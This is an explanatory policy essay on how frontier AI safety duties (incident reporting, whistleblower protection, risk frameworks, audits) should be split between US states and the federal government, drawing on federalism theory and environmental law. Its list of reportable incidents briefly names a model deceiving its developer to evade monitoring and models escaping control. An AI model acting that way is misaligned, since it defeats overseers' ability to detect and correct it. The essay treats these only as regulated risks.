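# Dividing Frontier AI Safety Regulation Between US States and the Federal Government

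## What frontier AI safety rules require and who enforces them now

Frontier AI safety regulation is the set of legal duties governments place on companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent disasters that those models could cause or help people cause. In the United States, these duties come almost entirely from state law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier statute since September 2025, and Congress has enacted none. Only California's is in force as of early December 2026; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Politicians and companies disagree over whether the states or the federal government should regulate frontier AI. For now, California's emergency services office collects the reports, and the state's attorney general can go to court over them.

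### The models and the companies that make them

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, defines "frontier" as whatever is most advanced at a given time. Companies need a more precise definition to know in advance whether a law covers them, and all three states base theirs on the amount of computation used in training. They define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data so that it can do many different tasks) that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a company can push an older model over the threshold by continuing to train it, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

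Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. Sexton calls it workable but wants definitions that track capability as the technology changes. In the findings of California's law, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them.

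The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Few companies qualify, mainly because training costs so much. New York's original text defined a frontier model as one that took more than $100 million of computing to train. Most of the companies that qualify are based in California, including OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and Google and Meta a short drive south. Developers offer the same model nationwide rather than a separate version for each state, so what California requires of them, or fails to require, also affects people in the other 49 states.

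### Four duties

The rules now on the books cover four safety functions. The simplest to picture is incident reporting. Suppose a company loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the developer must report this to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, so that public authorities learn of a danger while they can still do something about it. The legal term for such an event is a critical safety incident. It also covers:

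- theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), if death or injury results;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

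Whistleblower protection covers information a company would rather not report. For example, if a California employee who manages these risks finds that her company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run, she may report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to fix it. The company may not punish her for reporting it or enforce a contract that forbids it.

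Catastrophic-risk disclosure is aimed mostly at the public. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If the company promises in its framework to put certain safeguards in place before releasing any model that could help someone make a pathogen, outsiders can compare that promise with what the company does. The state also receives a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from the company's internal use of its models.

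Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside review of developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, publish a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. This compliance audit establishes whether the company does what its published framework says. None of the three states requires developers to let outsiders evaluate a model's capabilities, for example by testing whether it can help someone build a weapon. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, said a company could follow its framework exactly, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI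 regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### Splitting a duty into tasks

Each of these functions involves four tasks: setting the rule, receiving the information, checking it, and punishing breaches. SB 53 already provides for splitting these tasks between governments, although much of the public argument about states versus Washington assumes that one government must do all four.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Developers could then choose to follow the federal rule instead, even if it does not require them to report to California. The federal government would set the rule and receive and check the reports, but a developer that broke the rule would also violate California law, and California's Attorney General could sue.

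New York and Illinois also accept a federal substitute, but with added conditions. Developers that take the federal route in New York must send the state a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's own. These provisions cannot be used yet because there is no federal counterpart. Congress has passed no such reporting law, though a regulation or even a guidance document would qualify.

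### How three states arrived at nearly the same law

California first considered a much stronger bill, SB 1047, a 2024 proposal by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build in a full shutdown capability before they began training a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the bill also included annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent after that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises it, that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk environment. The law he signed a year later, SB 53,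 also selects models by size but requires less of their developers.

Between Wiener's two bills, Newsom convened a group of researchers and policy experts, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold most of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this pattern. Legislators dropped the first bill's shutdown requirement and its duties before training, and extended the reporting deadline to 15 days. They added an outside audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal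 Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier rules from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025), but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it in the new year. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewritten version, which repealed the December text and replaced it with one very similar to California's SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the annual audit, and the protections for employees. It also cut the maximum penalties from 10 and 30 million dollars to 1 and 3 million. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and gave its regulator broad power to write further rules, which California's emergency office lacks. Some commentary still describes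 the repealed version. For instance, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) attributes to New York a threshold of 100 casualties, but the current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at more than 50, as California does.

Illinois was the last state to pass its law and did so most easily. SB 315 cleared the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but its representative told a Senate committee that aligned state laws could set a national direction in the meantime. The main complaint came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, which said the audit requirement would force private firms to make highly subjective judgements without national standards to guide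 them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; rewritten 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
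| Who sues over breaches | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The Illinois act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, although Dougherty gives 2028 as the starting date for the whole law.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, against about 20 percent of the population, and conclude that the states have set a de facto national standard. Dougherty reports the estimate without explaining how it was made, so it is best treated as rough, but the conclusion does not depend on it much. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), reaches the same conclusion because developers will operate their models in these three states and nationwide. A company with its headquarters and staff in California can also hardly avoid that state's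 law. The standard is national only in practice, though. New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

The three statutes appear to have gone unamended through the autumn of 2026, but California adopted further measures alongside its statute. Xinhua reports that Newsom signed two auditing bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may perform the audits the law covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that a California-only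 regime would arrive before national and international standards had settled. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). No fourth state had passed a similar law by late October, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed the same three. CSIS counted bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed by mid-year.

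### The federal side

The federal government has no frontier AI safety statute to enforce. Its main technical body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. A June 2026 executive order also invited companies to give the government early access to their models. Both arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Several bills pending in Congress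 would create binding federal duties. The federal government can already bind developers by other means. On 12 June 2026, it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But export control governs who may use a model, and it gives no agency a way to demand an incident report or check whether a company follows its own framework.

If Congress legislates, what happens to the state laws will depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. States also preempt local law. SB 53 overrides any rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk that a California city or county adopted in 2025 or later, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress can write its law as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which does not. If a federal law required incident reports within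 72 hours, Illinois could still require them within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. People who agree on nearly every duty can still disagree about which of the two to choose. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the substance of the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism".

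## Five tests for choosing the level of government

People who call frontier AI a national issue may mean that a disaster starting in one state would hurt people in others, that only the federal government can hire enough experts, or that companies cannot cope with fifty versions of one rule. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they call for different remedies. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, accused a critic of conflating such claims in a debate over who should control pollution. If one state's smoke drifts into the next, the federal government needs a rule about drifting smoke. It needs to take over all pollution control only if state politics fails everywhere and federal politics does better.

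Economists and legal scholars have developed five arguments about which level of government should regulate, in enough detail to use them as tests. They concern spillovers, scale and expertise, the cost of differing rules, learning from experiments, and backup when a regulator fails. Most of this work is about taxes, schools and pollution, so some of it applies only loosely to AI. The tests also don't settle whether a duty is worth imposing at all. Daniel Esty, one of the critics Revesz was answering, later argued that how governments regulate matters much more than which government does it. A framework requirement that lets companies promise very little will do little good whether California or the federal government imposes it.

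### Spillovers

In 1972 Wallace Oates proved the decentralisation theorem, which holds that without spillovers or economies of scale, local governments provide a public good at least as well as a central one (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, 2016). The proof assumes that a central government supplies the same amount everywhere, while each local government can choose its own. Suppose Vermonters will pay a lot for very clean drinking water and Nevadans would rather spend the money on roads. A single national standard disappoints at least one of them, and if neither state's water reaches the other, nobody gains from making them agree.

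Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, later sorted pollution into three cases, according to what determines the environmental quality Q in a given place i:

- Q_i = f(E), where E is the whole country's emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same thing wherever it comes from, so no state controls its own outcome and the central government should set the standard.
- Q_i = g(e_i), where e_i is the emissions in that place alone. Drinking water comes close to this, and local governments should set their own standards.
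- Q_i = h(e_1, …, e_n), where quality depends on the pattern of emissions across every place, as with acid rain. Most real cases look like this. Oates expects some central intervention here but says that uniform national standards will generally be inefficient.

Catastrophic risk from frontier models resembles the carbon dioxide case. If thieves steal a model's weights and use them to attack power grids, it makes no difference to a Texan whether the developer trained the model in San Francisco or Austin. A Texas hospital that uses a model badly, however, mostly harms Texans. Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey's matching principle (1996) holds that a regulator's territory should be about as large as the area the harm reaches. By that principle, Texas should regulate the hospital's use of the model, while the risk of stolen weights calls for regulation at the federal level at least. Even federal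 regulation may not reach far enough, since some harms, such as the spread of a pathogen, can cross national borders. *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Grillaert, Kennedy and Okolo, 2025) points out that only sovereign nations can take part in efforts such as the international network of AI safety institutes.

When a harm would extend beyond a state's borders, the state's rules are likely to be too weak or too strict, depending on whether it has developers. California has about 12 percent of the US population, so if a disaster would hurt Americans everywhere equally, its legislators have reason to count only about 12 percent of the harm. The jobs and tax revenue lost by driving developers away, however, would be nearly all Californian, which points to rules that are too weak. A state with no developers has the opposite incentive, because its residents share in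 the protection while companies elsewhere pay for it, so its rules may be too strict.

In a 2003 model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, decentralising generally works better when spillovers are weak, and centralising when they are strong. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, treat this as the standard view but list exceptions, such as when governments can pay one another and so may resolve spillovers without central help. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) adds a model in which stronger spillovers can weaken the case for centralising. This can happen when local governments choose to spend more than the central government would, because stronger spillovers let people elsewhere benefit more from that spending.

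As of 2026, California has passed a frontier AI safety law and Congress has not. Any safety benefit from California's law also reaches the other 49 states. The standard models compare state regulation with a central government that does regulate, so spillovers are a good reason to pass a federal law but a poor reason to remove state laws before one exists.

A related fear, the race to the bottom, can arise even when the harm stays local. A state lowers its standards to attract a factory, its neighbour does the same to compete, and both end up with more pollution than their residents want. Legal academics once took this for granted as a reason for federal pollution law. Revesz made four arguments against it. First, states competing for factories are selling the right to locate there, and competition between sellers is usually good. Second, he cited a 1988 model by Oates and Robert Schwab,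 in which jurisdictions compete for mobile capital. Each ends up taxing capital at just the cost of the services it uses, and tightens its environmental standard until the value residents place on a little more cleanliness equals the wages they would lose, which is the best outcome for society as a whole. Third, he granted that states may behave strategically in ways the model leaves out, but argued that this could make standards too strict as easily as too lax, and excessive strictness would call for a federal ceiling instead of a floor. Finally, he argued that if Congress stopped states competing over pollution, they would compete over something else, such as taxes.

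Esty replied that states, unlike small sellers in a large market, do act strategically. Oates, whose model Revesz relied on, acknowledged that it assumes jurisdictions are too small to affect the price of capital, ignore their neighbours' moves, and can charge firms and residents separately for what each uses. If a state can tax only capital, it loses school funding whenever a firm leaves, which gives it a reason to adopt lax standards. Theory alone can't show whether states tend towards lax or strict standards.

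Few of those assumptions hold for frontier AI. California is not small, and there are only a handful of large developers. Revesz acknowledged that a firm with market power can extract a lax standard and that a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. In frontier AI, both sides have some market power. A developer also gains less by moving than a factory would. If it closes its Manhattan office, it must still file reports with New York for as long as New Yorkers use its models.

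### Scale and expertise

Some regulatory work costs the same however many people it protects. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires scarce biologists, secure computers and access to the model. If fifty states each build a team to do this, they pay fifty times for the same result. Revesz, who otherwise favoured the states, accepted this argument for assessing risks. He found it much less convincing for setting standards, where there is less duplicated work to avoid and a central regulator will struggle to respond to regional differences.

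Evaluating models' capabilities is the expensive part of regulating frontier AI. Receiving incident reports takes a secure mailbox and some staff on call, and every state already has an attorney general who can sue. Economies of scale therefore support having a single national body for capability evaluations, but they give little reason to move incident reports or lawsuits to the federal government.

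States may also lack the skill to do the work, even with enough money. In *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* (1996), Esty warned that handing everything back to the states could weaken the science behind pollution rules, because states had limited technical capacity. In the same debate, Peter Swire thought the scale argument had lost force as many states built large and sophisticated environmental agencies. State AI regulators have no such history. In *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), Rubenstein also worries that states with money and expertise can oversee AI in ways that leave people in other states more exposed.

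However, this waste occurs only if many states do the same work, and so far no state frontier law requires capability evaluations. States can also rely on findings that someone else has paid for. Oates thought the central government's role should include providing research and guidance for state and local governments to use. If CAISI shared its test results with state regulators, the country would pay for the expertise once and states could keep their own rules. But CAISI would have to agree to share the results, and it depends on companies giving it access voluntarily.

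### The cost of differing rules

Suppose complying with a duty costs a developer F the first time, plus d for each further version that differs from the first. With n regimes, the total is F + (n − 1)d, which the table gives for three values of d.

| Number of regimes | Identical texts (d = 0) | Small differences (d = 0.1F) | Each version as costly as the first (d = F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F |
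| 3 | F | 1.2F | 3F |
| 50 | F | 5.9F | 50F |

If all fifty states adopt the same text and accept the same document, complying costs a developer hardly more than it would in a single state. People who complain of a patchwork often count state laws, but the count is of little use without an estimate of d.

In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier worries that if one state changes how a company trains its model, the model changes for everyone, because developers cannot afford 50 training runs, each of which may last several months. He contrasts this with California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. Farmers in other states can afford to build new pens, but training a second frontier model is a billion-dollar undertaking.

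Frazier is right about rules of that kind, but the three state laws are mostly of a different kind. A company can publish documents, report incidents and hire an auditor without retraining a model. The deployment ban that New York dropped came closer to what he fears, because it could have forced a developer to change a model or keep it off the market. Revesz made a similar distinction for pollution. He accepted that uniform national rules can make sense for products such as cars and pesticides, where different versions would split the market and lose the savings from large-scale production. He saw less need for uniformity when a state regulates only how a factory operates, since the factory's goods can still be sold everywhere.

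For reporting and disclosure, d is probably small now. A developer that reports within New York's 72 hours will normally also have met California's 15-day deadline. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, judged that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers. Rubenstein expects fragmented rules to burden smaller firms most, but the heaviest frontier duties do not apply to them. He also argues that the industry is partly responsible for the patchwork, because its lobbying against federal rules left a gap for the states to fill.

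Identical state laws can still lead to different requirements. Three attorneys general and three court systems may interpret the same sentence differently, and New York's regulator can write further rules. State privacy law shows how far requirements can diverge. Grillaert and colleagues count 19 states with comprehensive privacy statutes and describe overlapping, inconsistent requirements that companies find confusing and costly to meet.

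### Learning from experiments

In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that stopped people from selling ice without a state licence. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Congress could then see what worked before imposing it on everyone. Oates's *Environmental Federalism* describes, for example, how state and local governments tried emissions trading before Congress drew on their experience to create a national programme in 1990.

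States can also run several experiments at once, as Rubenstein points out. At least 20 states passed laws against deceptive AI-generated depictions of politicians before the 2024 elections, while bills in Congress failed. Many but not all of these states required malicious intent, most exempted satire, and each chose how long before an election its rule would apply. Judges and legislators can now compare how these versions fare under the First Amendment.

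Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy, in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009), argued that states will run too few policy experiments. A state that tries something new bears the consequences if it fails, while other states can copy it without that risk if it succeeds, so each has a reason to wait. The frontier AI laws fit this argument only partly. New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, but California still went first, perhaps because politicians get more attention for being first than for copying.

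Frontier AI raises two harder problems for the laboratory idea. First, one model serves all fifty states, so Brandeis's proviso about the rest of the country isn't met. Frazier argues that people with no vote in California would lose out if a California rule delayed a model. Second, catastrophes are, with luck, too rare to compare. If none occurs in the next five years, nobody will know whether New York's shorter reporting deadline was better than California's. Officials can still learn how many reports arrive, what they cost to prepare, whether anyone acts on them, and whether the Illinois auditors find broken promises. But they can compare states in these ways only while the laws differ, and laws similar enough to bring d down to zero leave little to compare. Illinois's audit duty is a sensible place to differ, because it adds one extra cost and what the auditors learn about a company is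 useful to every state.

Bullock argues for learning from the history of technology. US cities were the first to regulate electricity. States took over from 1907, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when a power plant had to be within a few miles of its customers. The obvious weakness in the comparison is that AI is developing faster, while electricity regulation took about fifty years to reach that settlement. Bullock argues from the pace of AI that Congress should keep any preemption short. When he wrote, in November 2025, ChatGPT had been public for less than three years.

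### Backup when a regulator fails

Regulators can be absent, lose interest or come under the influence of the companies they oversee. William Buzbee, in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), defended federal floors and criticised ceilings partly for this reason. A floor lets other governments add protection if the federal standard is weak or out of date. A ceiling prevents this, so a mistake lasts until the institution that made it corrects it, and an industry that wants a weak rule has to persuade only that institution.

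To illustrate what a second regulator adds, suppose a developer fails to report a quarter of its incidents, and a regulator overlooks one in five of the reports it receives. One regulator then misses 40 percent of all incidents (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2). Two regulators who read the reports independently would both overlook a given report 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so together they miss 28 percent of incidents (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04). A third would cut this to 25.6 percent.

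Adding regulators cannot reduce the share of missed incidents below 25 percent, because developers do not report that 25 percent. Someone else has to reveal those incidents, such as an employee, an auditor or a victim. If employees revealed one in five of them, two regulators would miss 23 percent of all incidents instead of 28, which is about twice the improvement from adding a third regulator.

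The benefit of a second regulator also depends on how independent it is of the first. If one office waits for the other's judgement, or both lack the same expertise, a second review adds little. Staff in each office may also be less careful because they assume the other is watching. Two Illinois offices receive incident reports, but offices of one state government are likely to share more blind spots than a state office and a federal one.

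The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is a reason to want one of the regulators outside the federal government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for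 the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

In this dispute, one part of the federal government was a customer that wanted fewer limits on a company's model, while another part, CAISI, tests that company's models for danger. Federal officials may be slow to act on a warning about a system the military relies on, whereas a state emergency office has no weapons programme to protect. A developer may also hesitate to send frank incident reports to a government that can shut it out of contracts.

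States also have conflicts of interest. California's budget depends on taxes from the companies it regulates, and Grillaert and colleagues treat Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as a warning that politicians can help an industry capture its regulator. Revesz doubted that the federal government was any less prone to capture. At either level, a few firms with a lot at stake can outorganise millions of citizens who each have a little at stake, and firms sometimes ask for regulation because it keeps competitors out. Each government can still serve as a backup for the other, even if neither is more trustworthy, as long as they are compromised in different ways. But a second regulator can punish harmless conduct, and if both hold details of a developer's security weaknesses, hackers have two places to steal them from.

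### Three positions on frontier AI

Frazier, Rubenstein and Bullock all accept that both levels of government have a role in regulating AI. They disagree about what states may do while Congress does nothing.

Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, argues from three principles he attributes to the founders. Matters that affect the country's economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, a state's power ends at its border however large its economy, and people should live under laws they had some say in. He concludes that the development of frontier models is a national matter and that states may regulate how people use those models within their borders, for example by policing deceptive practices or setting standards for what their own agencies buy. Courts would have to decide whether the Constitution requires this division. As policy, his proposal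 gives most weight to spillovers and the cost of differing rules.

The difficulty is his further claim that federal inaction on a national issue does not permit the states to act. His main example is biological weapons. He cites researchers who found that technical defences against AI-assisted attacks rest on unfounded assumptions, and he calls for a national effort. If Congress does not undertake one, his rule leaves no government with authority over the developers.

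Rubenstein starts from the opposite legal premise, that federal law can displace state law but the absence of federal law cannot. He describes three possible arrangements. In "AI federalism by default", states fill the gaps that Congress leaves and courts settle the conflicts. In "AI federalism by design", Congress assigns the roles. He prefers a "dynamic" mixture in which both levels act, clash and adjust, because a single national policy requires agreement on its goals, and Americans are far from agreeing. He does not assume that states will get it right. His argument rests mostly on learning and backup, and he admits that the arrangement brings inefficiency and gaps in enforcement. Those problems are tolerable for election deepfakes, but they would be much more serious if state and federal officials were still arguing over who was in charge in the first hours after someone stole a model's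 weights.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, takes a position between theirs. He agrees with Frazier that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier development, because so much of it is interstate commerce. But he wants Congress to displace only as much state law as it replaces. If it enacted whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers, it could preempt the matching parts of SB 53 but should leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. His model of a narrow approach is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left them free to license pilots and zone the land around airports. Where Congress has preempted more broadly, as with medical devices, it has also built an elaborate federal system. Bullock accepts that Congress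 may sometimes decide that neither level should regulate something, provided the decision is deliberate and covers a narrow area. He suggests that preemption might last two years, since even three may be too long for AI.

His matching rule is the most practical of the three, but matching by subject can still leave some regulatory tasks uncovered. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal office and preempted state reporting laws in exchange. The federal and state laws would cover the same subject, but if the office had too few staff to read the reports and no power to fine anyone, Congress would have removed the states' power to check reports and punish violations without replacing it. The rule works better if Congress applies it task by task. Congress could then preempt a state's reporting rule once a federal one exists, but leave the state's enforcement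 power in place until a federal enforcer has the staff and legal authority to take over.

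## How environmental law divides the work

Congress has divided the tasks of environmental regulation between the federal government and the states for more than fifty years. It usually uses cooperative federalism, in which a federal agency, normally the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets a standard and states carry it out under the agency's supervision with their own inspectors and courts. Congress has also used other divisions. The table shows who mainly performs each task under four statutory arrangements, with the two halves of the right-to-know law listed separately.

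| | Sets the rule | Receives information | Checks it | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air | EPA sets limits; states write plans to meet them | States, which share data with EPA | States, with EPA reviewing their plans | States; EPA and citizens can also act |
| Car emissions under the California waiver | California, with EPA's permission | California | California | California and states that copy its rule |
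| Chemical accidents and stocks | Congress and EPA | State and local emergency bodies | State and local bodies, and EPA | EPA; states, localities and citizens can sue |
| Yearly toxic releases | Congress and EPA | EPA and the states; EPA publishes | Mainly EPA | EPA; citizens can sue |
| Chemicals in commerce | States until EPA acts, then EPA | Mainly EPA | Mainly EPA | EPA, and states with identical rules |

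### National air standards and state plans

The original Clean Air Act of 1963 gave the federal government little to do. It mostly limited federal officials to supporting research and resolving cross-border pollution when a governor invited them, according to *Downwind and out* (2021), a paper on where companies put power plants. Congress rebuilt the act in 1970. The current version works like this:

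1. EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants, including ozone and lead.
2. Each state has up to three years to submit a plan for meeting a new limit. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the plan must contain enforceable limits on emissions and a system for monitoring the air. The state must also show that it has the staff, money and legal authority to carry the plan out, and must stop its polluters from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet the limits.
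3. EPA approves or rejects the plan.
4. The state inspects polluters and punishes violations.
5. If a state submits no plan, or an inadequate one, EPA must write a federal plan within two years unless the state fixes the problem first. EPA can also hold up some federal highway money after 24 months.

Suppose Ohio's plan caps solvent fumes from paint factories and one factory exceeds its cap. Ohio would normally enforce the cap. If it does nothing, EPA can act against the factory and a neighbour can sue, as EPA's *Basic Information about Air Quality SIPs* explains. EPA has this power only after it approves the plan. The factory has one cap to meet, whoever enforces it. Congress could do the same for frontier AI by writing one reporting duty and letting both a federal agency and state attorneys general enforce it.

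Either level of government can still fail to do its part. *EPA Enforcement Falls to Record Low Under Trump 2.0* (Davis, 2026) describes three studies that found federal environmental enforcement at a record low in the second Trump administration's first year. States may usually set stricter limits than EPA's, but many have passed laws barring their own agencies from doing so, according to *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026). A federal floor for frontier AI would likewise let states set stricter rules but give them no reason to.

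The state plans have no obvious counterpart in AI. They exist because Los Angeles, with its traffic and mountains, needs different measures from rural Iowa to reach the same air quality. A frontier model does not vary between states in that way, so fifty plans for managing its risks would mostly repeat one another.

### What states do with the power to enforce

Cooperative federalism depends on states enforcing federal standards even when the benefits go elsewhere. *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman 2004) tested whether they do so for river pollution. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, any factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit with numerical limits. EPA issues the permits until it authorises a state to take over. States took over in different years, and seven had not by 1995, so Sigman could compare the same stretch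 of river before and after the state upstream gained control.

She used 4,704 summer averages from 501 monitoring stations, covering 1973 to 1995. She measured water quality with an index of five common pollutants, including faecal bacteria and nitrogen. The average score was about 60, which means the water was clean enough for fishing but slightly too dirty for swimming. Her model estimated a separate baseline for each station and adjusted for factors such as income, land use and river flow.

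After the upstream state took over its permits, water quality downstream was about 4 percent lower (standard error 1.6 percentage points). Among stations within 50 miles of the border, the fall was about 3 percent. Rivers that form a border were 6 percent dirtier if at least one of the two states ran its own permits, but this result was not statistically significant when only stations within 50 miles were counted. A state's takeover had no detectable effect on its own water in general. This suggests that states became careless only where the pollution would affect people in another state.

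States had plenty of discretion in applying federal environmental law. In fiscal year 1995, they carried out 81 percent of inspections and 77 percent of administrative actions against violators. Federal auditors found that permit limits for sewage works of similar size differed by several orders of magnitude. EPA could in principle take back a state's authority, but when Arkansas refused to impose federal limits it thought too strict, the regional EPA office called doing so "an unrealistic option".

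Sigman estimated the environmental damage downstream at $17 million in 1983, excluding any spending by downstream states on extra cleaning. Another study using the same survey of what people would pay for clean water estimated the act's total benefits at $11 billion a year. Sigman did not think her findings necessarily supported more central control, because federal standards had been in place throughout and had not stopped the free riding, and the loss from free riding might be smaller than the value of letting states adapt the rules. She suggested that the federal government could instead charge or subsidise states according to how their choices affect others.

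The same weakness would affect a federal AI statute that left all the checking to states. A state attorney general with a limited budget may prefer a case about local fraud to one about a model that mostly endangers people elsewhere. States would have a little more incentive to police AI than river pollution, because a river carries pollution away from the state that tolerated it, while Californians would remain exposed to a model that California failed to police.

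States might also enforce rules leniently against in-state companies to attract investment, which is called a race to the bottom. Researchers can test for this by checking whether a state's enforcement follows that of the states it competes with, and whether it does so only when the state is stricter than they are, since a laxer state would feel no pressure to tighten.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, ran this test on state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to each other, but not in the lopsided way a race to the bottom would predict. The political science site Good Authority took this as reason to doubt that such a race was happening. In his dissertation, Konisky found that some states weakened their efforts under competition while others strengthened them. Konisky and Woods later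 returned to the question in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, using 35 years of data on surface mining and air pollution. They did find the lopsided pattern, and in mining it was stronger under Republican presidents.

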